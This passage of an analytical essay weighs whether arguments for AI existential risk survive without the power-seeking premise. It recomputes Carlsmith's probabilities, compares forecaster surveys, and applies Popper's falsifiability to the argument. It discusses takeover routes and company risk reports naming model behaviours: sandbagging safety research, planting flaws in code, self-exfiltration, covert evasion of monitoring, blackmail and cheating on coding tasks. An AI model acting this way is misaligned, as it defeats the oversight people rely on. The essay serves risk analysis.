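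If alignment hadn't been solved, Team B would have to spend time on it. The sceptic supposed that Team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and that the team in the lead takes everything. Team B spends a month on safety work that has a 50% chance of succeeding. It will then stay ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which happens a third of the time, and it will have an aligned AI in half of those cases:

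1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

If alignment had already been solved, Team B would not have needed the safety work and its chance would have been 1/2, so the whole difference comes from misalignment. The sceptic thought a team would face this disadvantage only once. But if every new generation of AI needed another month of safety work, Team B could fall further behind each time, and cautious people might eventually have no influence left.

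So misalignment can make selection much more dangerous, but it isn't always involved. A system that gathers power because its owner told it to is doing what the owner intended. The likely results, concentrated power or war, wouldn't be caused by misalignment. If competition instead rewarded traits that nobody wanted, such as a talent for escaping oversight, the successful systems would be misaligned and would seek power over people. The argument would then rely on the power-seeking premise again, but systems wouldn't need to work out that power is useful, because those that happened to gather it would spread anyway. This would partly answer Thorstad, who asks why training would produce systems that want so much power. But competition rewards a system for getting ahead of its rivals, which may take far less power than controlling all of humanity.

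### The routes compared

Gradual disempowerment gives the fullest answers to the four questions. But only the version with mildly misaligned systems could explain how ordinary faults lead to disempowerment without reintroducing power-seeking.

| Route | Why people come to harm | Why the harm is so large | Why nobody corrects it | Why the effects add up | Role of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
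| Destructive system | It wants to kill, or kills as a side effect | It has or gathers weapons and resources | Nobody survives; otherwise people probably recover | One system may be enough | Essential, but killing everyone probably takes power |
| Gradual disempowerment, aligned systems | Institutions stop needing people | Whole societies change | Economy, culture and state weaken together, though some leaders might keep control | Similar incentives operate everywhere | None |
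| Gradual disempowerment, mildly misaligned systems | Systems divert resources and play down the danger | People rely on them for almost everything | Many users prefer not to know, though better alignment could end it | Competition rewards similar faults | Essential |
| Accumulating disruptions | Misuse, job losses and errors weaken society | Failures spread through connected systems | Shocks outpace recovery; no clear reason for permanence | Each failure adds to the strain | Small |
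| Selection for power | The winners gather power at others' expense | They displace their rivals | Anyone who holds back loses influence | Competition favours the same trait | None if systems serve their owners; otherwise power-seeking returns |

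## Whether the widened argument can be given a probability

Misaligned systems might disempower humanity without seeking power, but the accounts of how they would do it are too sketchy to show how likely this is. The narrow argument has a published probability for each premise. Adding the chance of disempowerment without power-seeking to these figures as an unknown shows what the probability of the widened argument would depend on.

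### Adding the unknown to Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He gave 65% to powerful planning systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to there being strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe ones being much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones. He then gave 65% to some systems seeking power in ways that do great damage, 40% to this growing until humanity permanently loses power, and 95% to that loss being an existential catastrophe. The product is 5.1%.

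Let M mean that the first three premises hold, S that the fourth does, and D that humanity permanently loses its power. Then

P(D|M) = P(D|M,S) × P(S|M) + P(D|M,not S) × P(not S|M)

The first part is 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26. In the second part, P(not S|M) is 0.35, but the chance of disempowerment without high-impact power-seeking is unknown. If we call it x, the probability of existential catastrophe is

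0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × (0.26 + 0.35x) × 0.95

| Chance of disempowerment without power-seeking (x) | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% |
| 0.4 | 7.9% |

Deleting the fourth premise and multiplying the other five also gives 7.9%. But deleting it adds an assumption that x is 0.4, which means that misaligned systems are as likely to disempower humanity when they don't seek power as when they do.

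That is hard to believe, because the 40% depends on the deleted premise. Carlsmith defines high-impact power-seeking as causing more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thinks the world would be in serious trouble by then, though it might still recover. Without that damage, there is much less reason to put disempowerment as high as 40%. His figures can't be used to estimate x either, since he explicitly leaves out misalignment that causes a catastrophe without power-seeking. The percentage point or two he would add for scenarios outside his premises is also for other kinds of power-seeking.

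The third premise needs changing too, because it is about systems that would seek power in unintended ways. Misalignment of any kind is much easier to produce, so widening the premise might raise its probability from 40% to 80%. The faults in the added cases don't lead to power-seeking, so those cases all belong in the second part of the sum. P(S|M) therefore falls by half, to 0.325, and the power-seeking part still contributes 5.1%. The total is then 10.5% if x is 0.2 and 5.7% if x is 0.02. The lower value of x may be more reasonable, because a wider category includes many more minor faults. Raising the third premise to 80% and deleting the fourth, with no other change, would overstate the total at 15.8%, three times the original estimate.

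The 95% may not apply to the widened argument either, because a peaceful loss of influence might not be an existential catastrophe. If that outcome had a 50% chance of being one, and a takeover still had a 95% chance, the 6.5% in the table would fall to 5.9%.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the original figures. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for his premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%. He reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

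### Routes with a common cause

The unknown x covers several routes, and adding up their probabilities requires knowing how they are related. Suppose there are five, each with a 2% chance of ending in disempowerment. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If the five routes can only happen together, their combined chance is 2%, the same as for any one of them. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* states the rule that a disaster with several sufficient causes is at least as likely as any one of them, but this rule doesn't determine how much more likely the disaster is.

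Routes to disempowerment probably fall somewhere in between, because several of them depend on people failing to respond. Suppose there is a 10% chance that institutions are as incompetent as Soares believes. If they are, each route has an independent 20% chance of succeeding; otherwise, none can succeed. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one succeeding is now 6.7%.

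The chance that at least one of several risks occurs can depend heavily on how correlated they are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. With exactly a 10% chance for each of the 18, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together.

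The risks overlap, since the list has separate entries for disinformation and for the loss of a shared sense of reality. A single propaganda campaign could count towards both, so adding up the risks would count it twice.

### How the layout of an argument changes the answer

People's estimates also depend on how the question is divided. Critics of Carlsmith's method worry about the multiple-stage fallacy, in which multiplying the probabilities of many stages gtoo low a result. One cause is reluctance to give any stage a very high probability. If an outcome needs ten stages and each has a 99% chance given the earlier ones, the outcome has about a 90% chance. Someone who never goes above 90% for a single stage will put it at 35% at most.

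Carlsmith lists two more causes. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give the later ones too low a probability. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false, which makes the product of the premises' probabilities a lower bound. But he also notes that some outcomes do need many conditions, and that putting an argument into fewer steps can hide them. As a check, he restated his own argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

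A list of routes has the opposite effect. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that people judge a hypothesis more likely when it is unpacked into specific possibilities. Death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is the same event as death from "an accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the original hypothesis.

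The same evidence could therefore leave readers more or less alarmed. A reader who works through five ways AI could disempower humanity will probably think disempowerment more likely than one who sees only the word. A list of ways to survive, like the four in *AI Survival Stories*, should lower the estimate. Either list can shift the estimate even if everything on it is true.

But leaving things out also misleads people. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams that divide the reasons a car won't start into branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". In one version of the experiment, mechanics assigned 100 breakdowns to the branches of a seven-branch tree. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the major branches. If those three accounted for 40 of the 100 breakdowns, the second group should have added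 all 40 to "all other problems". In general, the researchers found that people were quite insensitive to what was missing, and that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed that when branches are left out of a fault tree, people don't move all of those branches' probability to "all other". One explanation they tested was that unlisted causes don't come to mind.

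These experiments are perhaps the best psychological case for the widened argument. Someone who has read only about power-seeking systems will probably give too little weight to everything else, and may act as if x were zero. The experiments can't show how far to raise x, because a car, unlike AI, has a known set of parts and a long record of breakdowns. They also apply to safety, since a reader who has seen only a list of dangers may neglect safeguards that nobody listed.

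### The route nobody has listed

Someone could try to correct for this neglect by assigning a probability to "some route not on the list", which philosophers call a catch-all. Carlsmith has a reason to want one, because he suspects that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. But a catch-all causes a problem when new evidence arrives.

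In Bayesian reasoning, people change their credence in a hypothesis according to how strongly it predicted the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The likelihood, P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For a specific route, we can estimate it at least roughly. For example, if AI systems were gradually taking over people's jobs and decisions, we would expect labour's share of income to fall. The likelihood of a catch-all hypothesis is an average over all the routes it contains, weighted by how probable each is, and nobody knows what those routes are.

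A serious early accident can be evidence for or against the catch-all, depending on how someone weights the routes within it, which in reality they couldn't name. Suppose there are just two routes, one with a 90% chance of producing such an accident and the other with a 10% chance. If the routes are equally probable, the chance of an accident given the catch-all is 50%. If the second route is nine times as probable as the first, the chance is only 18%. Suppose also that the chance of an accident is 30% if the catch-all is false, and that someone begins with a 5% credence in the catch-all. If an accident then happens, their credence should rise to about 8% under the first weighting but fall to about 3% under the second.

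People can still give a catch-all a starting probability. They might base it on how often earlier lists of dangers missed the disaster that happened, although they would have to decide which lists were similar enough to count. A more thorough search for routes would also leave less for the catch-all to cover. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, complain that current methods test selectively and often make no serious attempt to assess the full set of pathways to harm. Their framework would make the known part of the estimate more complete, but people couldn't tell from the search how much it had missed.

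There may also be unknown ways to survive, since Dung's fifth survival story may not be the last. Anyone who assigns 5% to unknown ways to fail and nothing to unknown ways to recover needs to defend that choice.

### How forecasters judged the premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with outstanding records in prediction contests) to review the six premises. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compares their final figures, from May 2023, with his own.

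| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses its power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
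| All six, estimated as a whole | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were twice as likely to arrive as Carlsmith did. Multiplying the first three figures gives 42% for them and 21% for him. But they thought such systems were about 20 times less likely to take over. The next two figures, which cover the step to disempowerment, multiply to 1.25% for them and 26% for him.

Including x has a much larger effect on the superforecasters' estimate than on Carlsmith's, because the superforecasters gave a 75% chance that misaligned systems would not seek power in a high-impact way, so the second part of the sum adds far more to the total. Multiplying their six figures gives 0.2%, and setting x at 5% raises this to 0.8%. The estimates of people who doubt the power-seeking premise therefore depend most on the other routes. However, someone who thinks humanity has only a 5% chance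 of losing power even after a trillion dollars of damage would probably put x much lower than 5%, and with x at 1% the total is 0.3%.

The gap between the 0.2% product and the superforecasters' overall figure of 1% may be partly an effect of using medians, though it looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 20%, and a third gives them 20% and 20%. Their overall estimates are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives 4%. The overall median is more than four times the product, even though no forecaster made a mistake.

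Carlsmith wrote that the results had made him only slightly more sceptical of his own view, because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. He was especially unwilling to defer to them on the last premise, because whether disempowerment is a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics. The same forecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, if such intelligence arrived by 2070. Their estimate was noticeably higher when the question was broader and covered a longer period.

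Track records don't yet show whether to believe superforecasters or subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022 and later checked the participants' answers to 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

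### The newest forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June, and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading models from September. Both define a catastrophe as an event that kills about a tenth of the world's population or more.

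| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The four models' own forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

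These forecasts measure deaths, whether or not misalignment is involved, rather than loss of control, so none of them is a probability for the widened argument. The models also forecast "AI-enabled human disempowerment" as a separate question, which is much closer to the argument's conclusion.

The probability can depend more on the outcome being forecast than on the forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes an exercise with 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%, a difference of more than 150 times. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse so severe that the economy or the population stayed tiny for a million years, so AI systems that took control and kept the economy growing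 might not cause one. When the question covered a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

AI forecasters may eventually help with the individual premises. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. One remaining challenge he names is conditional forecasting, which means predicting what will happen if something else happens first. Each of Carlsmith's premises after the first is a conditional forecast, and so is x.

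### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how his post and a colleague's resignation brought the debate to a much wider audience. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded by republishing an essay from two years earlier. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

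In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This is possible for asteroids, because physics and thousands of smaller impacts can be used to estimate how often a huge one will occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third is to trust a forecaster's judgement, which would require a track record on this kind of question.

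They argue that no track record could be good enough. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event and reported it, except that she never went below 1%, would call a one-in-a-million danger a 1% danger, overstating it by a factor of ten thousand. Yet showing that she was worse than a forecaster who always reported the true probability would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and around a trillion with another.

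This is a strong argument that a good record of predicting elections is no reason to trust someone's estimate of a small probability. It shows that an exaggeration could go unnoticed, but not that anyone has exaggerated. To argue that forecasters have, Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on selection, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar selection effect for himself and the people he discusses AI risk with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters could also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

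One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also work if the risk is high. This seems right, and it weakens the essay's advice more than its criticism of probability estimates.

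In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus argues that probabilities for rare events can be useful for policy and can complement tools such as scenario planning. She adds that they help people track who predicts AI progress accurately. That last benefit is real, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI progress, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) is harsher and accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on a probability that nobody can justify to the people the policy would burden, not to giving a unique event a probability in principle.

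Smaller disasters might eventually supply better evidence. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that we may learn something about larger losses of money or life from those on a scale we can observe. Experts on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, so there may be more such losses to observe. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that deaths caused by AI can provide this evidence yet, because there have been too few to establish a trend, and any trend would describe current technology rather than the systems people are worried about.

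It is also unclear what policies the forecasters assume. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict AI. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their optimism as a reason not to restrict it. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers argued that we can estimate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody intervened, but that AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them.

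A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would reduce the risk, and that depends on x even when the total risk is very uncertain. Suppose a safety measure halves the chance that misaligned systems seek power in a high-impact way, but does nothing about their other faults. With Carlsmith's figures and x at zero, the measure cuts the risk from 5.1% to 2.6%. With x at 0.2, the risk falls only from 6.5% to 5.2%, because some of the systems that no longer seek power disempower humanity by another route. With x at 0.4, the measure doesn't reduce the risk at all.

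## Whether the widened argument can be tested

Better evidence could narrow the range of reasonable estimates of x, the chance of disempowerment without power-seeking, but only if some observations are more likely when x is high than when it is low. Critics of the best-known argument for AI catastrophe object that nothing anyone could observe in time would count against it. This may be a bigger problem for an argument that allows any route to disempowerment.

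### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unfalsifiable. As they read it, the book claims that current training methods will produce AI systems with preferences very unlike ours, and that these systems will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they want predictions about the systems that come before it. They argue that a theory about the results of training should yield predictions about the models developers are training now. If it yields predictions only about superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

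Barnett and colleagues also criticize how the argument's defenders have treated new evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way. Yet according to Barnett and colleagues, they have consistently responded to apparent counterevidence by saying it was compatible with their theory all along.

The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work some people think will help to destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the argument failing, but that doesn't affect whether anyone can test it.

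Yudkowsky and Soares think a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office, but without specific evidence of a plot the idea is implausible. That is true, but only because we already know that hardly any coworkers are poisoners. If poisoners and generous people were equally likely to bring cookies, we couldn't use the cookies to tell them apart. Nobody knows as much about the motives of superhuman systems as we know about those of coworkers.

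The critics' two main complaints are also hard to reconcile. They say that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would most naturally predict models plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever observe. If the theory does predict this, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Perhaps the critics mean that the theory would be testable if its defenders stopped making exceptions, but that criticizes the defenders more than the theory.

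How testable the theory is also depends on how gradually AI improves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can try out ideas only on systems too weak to take over, and that those ideas must then work the first time on systems strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period between these two stages, and compare AI systems in that period to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world. If they are right, people can observe systems that are able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others. Those observations would be much better evidence about dangerous motives than anything a chatbot does.

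An EA Forum reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until systems are very capable. The reader added that a logical argument about the future doesn't fail because evidence is missing today, and that when researchers produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial. Critics who ask for evidence should be able to describe what they would accept. But a logical argument still depends on its premises, and a premise about what training produces needs evidence.

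### Why the charge is worse for a wider argument

The book makes a version of the narrow argument, because the AI systems it describes would overpower humanity in pursuit of their own goals. Its argument depends on the claims that the systems' preferences would be alien and that nearly any such preferences would be fatal to people. The widened argument depends on fewer claims, so an observation that counts against the book may not count against the widened argument.

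Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that every item on the list is distinctly human. Their objection is reasonable against a theory of alien drives, but it doesn't weaken Amodei's version, because he expects models to pick up humanlike characters from their training text, some of them paranoid or violent. And if the misbehaviour had looked inhuman, he could have counted it among the other strange results of training.

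His later claims are easier to test. Researchers could measure what fraction of these behaviours are persistent or destructive, but he gives no estimate, so only finding none would contradict him. If he had predicted that one unwanted trait in a hundred would last through a week of unsupervised work, evidence could easily prove him wrong.

Another EA Forum reader thought the dispute about alien preferences was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too. Someone replied that this might be worth arguing but was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Both had a point. If a defender responds to criticism of a premise by finding that the conclusion doesn't need it, the new argument may well be better, but it has one fewer premise that evidence could contradict.

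### How the arguments shifted

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traces an earlier change in the case for AI risk, which followed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom focused on alignment and assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive through a sudden jump in capability, and he concluded that existential catastrophe was likely. His argument relied heavily on this jump to explain how one system could get far enough ahead of all the others to dominate the world, why people couldn't solve alignment by trial and error, and why a system might behave well until it turned on them.

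Later arguments dropped parts of the original one. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still focused on alignment but no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They argued that human values could gradually lose their influence as misaligned systems spread through the economy. Others worried about misuse, wars between great powers, or competition that erodes values, none of which requires misalignment. Adamczewski found that people had generally made these arguments in less detail than the original, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. It also wasn't always clear which argument motivated the people working on AI safety.

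The argument lost some testable content when it dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But in comments on Adamczewski's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah explained that without a jump we would expect to see weaker systems fail to hide their misaligned goals, or try and fail to deceive people. An argument that assumes gradual progress and deceptive systems therefore predicts failed deception in the years before any catastrophe. Gradual progress also makes it less clear why people wouldn't correct the misalignment early. Shah suggested that it might be obvious but hard to fix, and that people might keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" to be useful. His suggestion is close to the scenario in which mildly misaligned systems gradually disempower people, and it needs the detail that Adamczewski found missing.

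There can be innocent reasons for a suspicious-looking change in the arguments for an unchanged conclusion. Richard Ngo, in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, thought that some explanations of such shifts would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Another explanation was that only the emphasis had changed, because people had misread the original arguments or their proponents had overemphasised some of their beliefs. He doubted that any single explanation accounted for most of the shift. A commenter on Adamczewski's post suggested that nobody had changed position, and that people who had always worried about misuse had come to be counted as part of the field.

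The suspicion is easier to settle for an individual. Someone who believed Bostrom's argument because they expected a jump, and then stopped expecting one, should have become less worried unless they found a new argument of equal strength. If their estimate of the risk didn't change, the jump probably wasn't their reason for it.

### Popper on content and probability

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), the philosopher Karl Popper explains why an argument gets harder to refute as it drops commitments. He recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case using his theory, although he had never seen the child, and said his "thousandfold experience" made him sure. Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as further support too.

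Popper came to think that no human behaviour could contradict such a theory. It could explain a man who drowns a child as feeling inferior and needing to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child as feeling inferior and needing to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, and the photographs astronomers took of an eclipse in 1919 could have shown otherwise. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that being impossible to refute is a flaw in a theory.

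Popper also connected testability to probability, since a statement is more probable the less it rules out. "It will rain somewhere in France this week" is more probable than "it will rain in Paris at noon tomorrow", but it is also harder to refute and much less useful to someone planning a picnic in Paris. Disempowerment by route A or route B is at least as probable as disempowerment by route A. A future in which B happens and A doesn't would refute a prediction of A but confirm a prediction of "A or B", so the futures that make the wider claim more probable can no longer refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises his view as holding that a theory's content varies inversely with its probability and directly with its testability.

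If the widened argument is robust only because it allows more futures, then it is hard to refute for the same reason. At the extreme, it claims that humanity will lose control of its future by some route, at some time. However well things went, humanity could still lose control later or by another route. A deadline such as Carlsmith's 2070 would help, but people would have to wait until 2070 to use it, and even then a 5% chance of catastrophe is compatible with either outcome.

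This verdict is less damaging than it may sound, because Popper thought untestable ideas could still be meaningful and important, even though they couldn't claim the support of evidence. He thought nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths, and gave the example of Empedocles, an ancient Greek who imagined evolution by trial and error long before anyone could test it.

### Lists of routes and "something will go wrong"

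Popper's point applies to any claim with an "or" in it, but people can still test some of these claims a piece at a time. A plane might crash because of its engines, wings or electronics, and engineers test its safety by testing each part. Every test that a part passes gives them more reason to think the plane is safe.

A list of specified routes works in the same way. Take the earlier example of five independent routes with a 2% chance each, and add an independent 5% chance for "some route not listed". The total is

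1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.95 = 14.1%

If research then rules out three of the listed routes, the total falls to 8.8%. If it rules out all five, the total is still 5%, because the research didn't cover the unlisted routes. That 5% comes from the catch-all, and it is very hard to change with evidence.

The argument becomes untestable in practice if its defenders add a new route whenever a critic refutes an old one and never lower their total probability. Popper complained that Marx's followers did something similar when they reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence after the theory's early predictions failed. People can discover new routes in good faith, but if they had already put 5% on unlisted routes, the probability of a newly discovered one should usually come out of that 5% instead of raising the total.

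Defenders sometimes reply that several independent lines of support make a claim stronger, not untestable. This is true when they all support one definite claim and any of them could have turned out differently. For example, we know that the Earth is round from the way ships disappear over the horizon, the shape of its shadow on the moon and photographs from space. Routes to disempowerment are alternatives, so evidence that AI is replacing workers doesn't support the idea that a model will decide to exterminate people. The reply therefore works only for a single route with several kinds of evidence behind it, although a long list of routes with a little evidence each can still add up to a serious risk.

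A better reply is that a warning doesn't have to meet the standards of a scientific theory. Popper wanted scientists to look for bold, improbable theories because these explain more. An engineer who warns that a bridge may collapse needs only a probability high enough to justify closing it, since she isn't trying to explain anything. She may be right to warn people even if she can't say which bolt will fail first.

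This seems right, but her warning still needs support, and support that can only ever grow isn't worth much. The laws of probability require that a person's present credence in a hypothesis H be the average of the credences they expect to have after looking at the evidence E:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Suppose someone thinks disempowerment has a 10% chance of happening, and that there is a 50% chance models will seriously misbehave in the coming year. If misbehaviour would raise their estimate of disempowerment to 16%, its absence must lower the estimate to 4%. Anyone who cites the misbehaviour of current models as support for the widened argument must therefore treat good behaviour as evidence against it, at least to some extent, and can't also hold that nothing observable today bears on the question.

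Expecting a single observation to settle the matter would be unfair, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Popper accepted that in practice one contrary result is never enough to falsify a theory, and that scientists often keep theories that much of the evidence contradicts.

### Company risk reports

AI companies have begun to publish more testable arguments, in reports that name particular pathways to severe harm and argue that each is unlikely. These reports resemble safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. In Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They published the report with an internal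 review and another by METR, an independent evaluator. The report also stated the conditions under which its analysis would cover a future model. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 described eight pathways and included a short section on others. A model might hold back effort on safety research or deliberately undermine it. It might plant flaws in code or training data to help later models, copy itself to outside computers, or run undetected inside the company. It might also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

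The August 2026 report turns this into a calculation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* both describe its structure. It divides misalignment into kinds that the company already knows about and kinds that it doesn't, and divides the unknown kinds by whether they would appear across many situations or only in particular ones. For each kind,

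expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Numbered claims then give reasons to think that particular terms are low. The first and most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the oversight Anthropic relies on. Many of the others rest on the argument that Anthropic would have noticed a serious fault and hasn't. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the monitoring is. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden fault, and monitoring would catch it 90% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If monitoring would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

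Anthropic concedes in the report that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false, so evidence of strong covert capabilities would undermine much of its case. This is roughly what Popper asked for when he wrote that people should agree in advance on what would count as a refutation. Mowshowitz agrees that the first claim is probably true for now, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice if it weren't, since it overlooked some serious misbehaviour in its own tests until a later review.

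Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It is at least clear which judgement changed and why, which is not true of most versions of the widened argument. But the labels are vague, so nobody outside the company could easily show that a risk was "low" rather than "very low".

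The reports also have to account for dangers they don't list. One of the claims in August was that the eight pathways are enough to consider. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says the support for this is essentially that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and found these eight. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight dangers doesn't rule out the rest. He compares it to testing a model on examples it hasn't seen. Success against the eight would be good evidence about unexpected dangers only if nobody had prepared for those eight in particular, but Anthropic had prepared for them.

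The alternative to widening the argument is to claim less. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic reworded some passages to specify that they concern faults similar to those found in that model, not all future alignment risks. The narrower claim gives less reassurance but is easier to check, whereas Popper held that claims that say more are easier to test.

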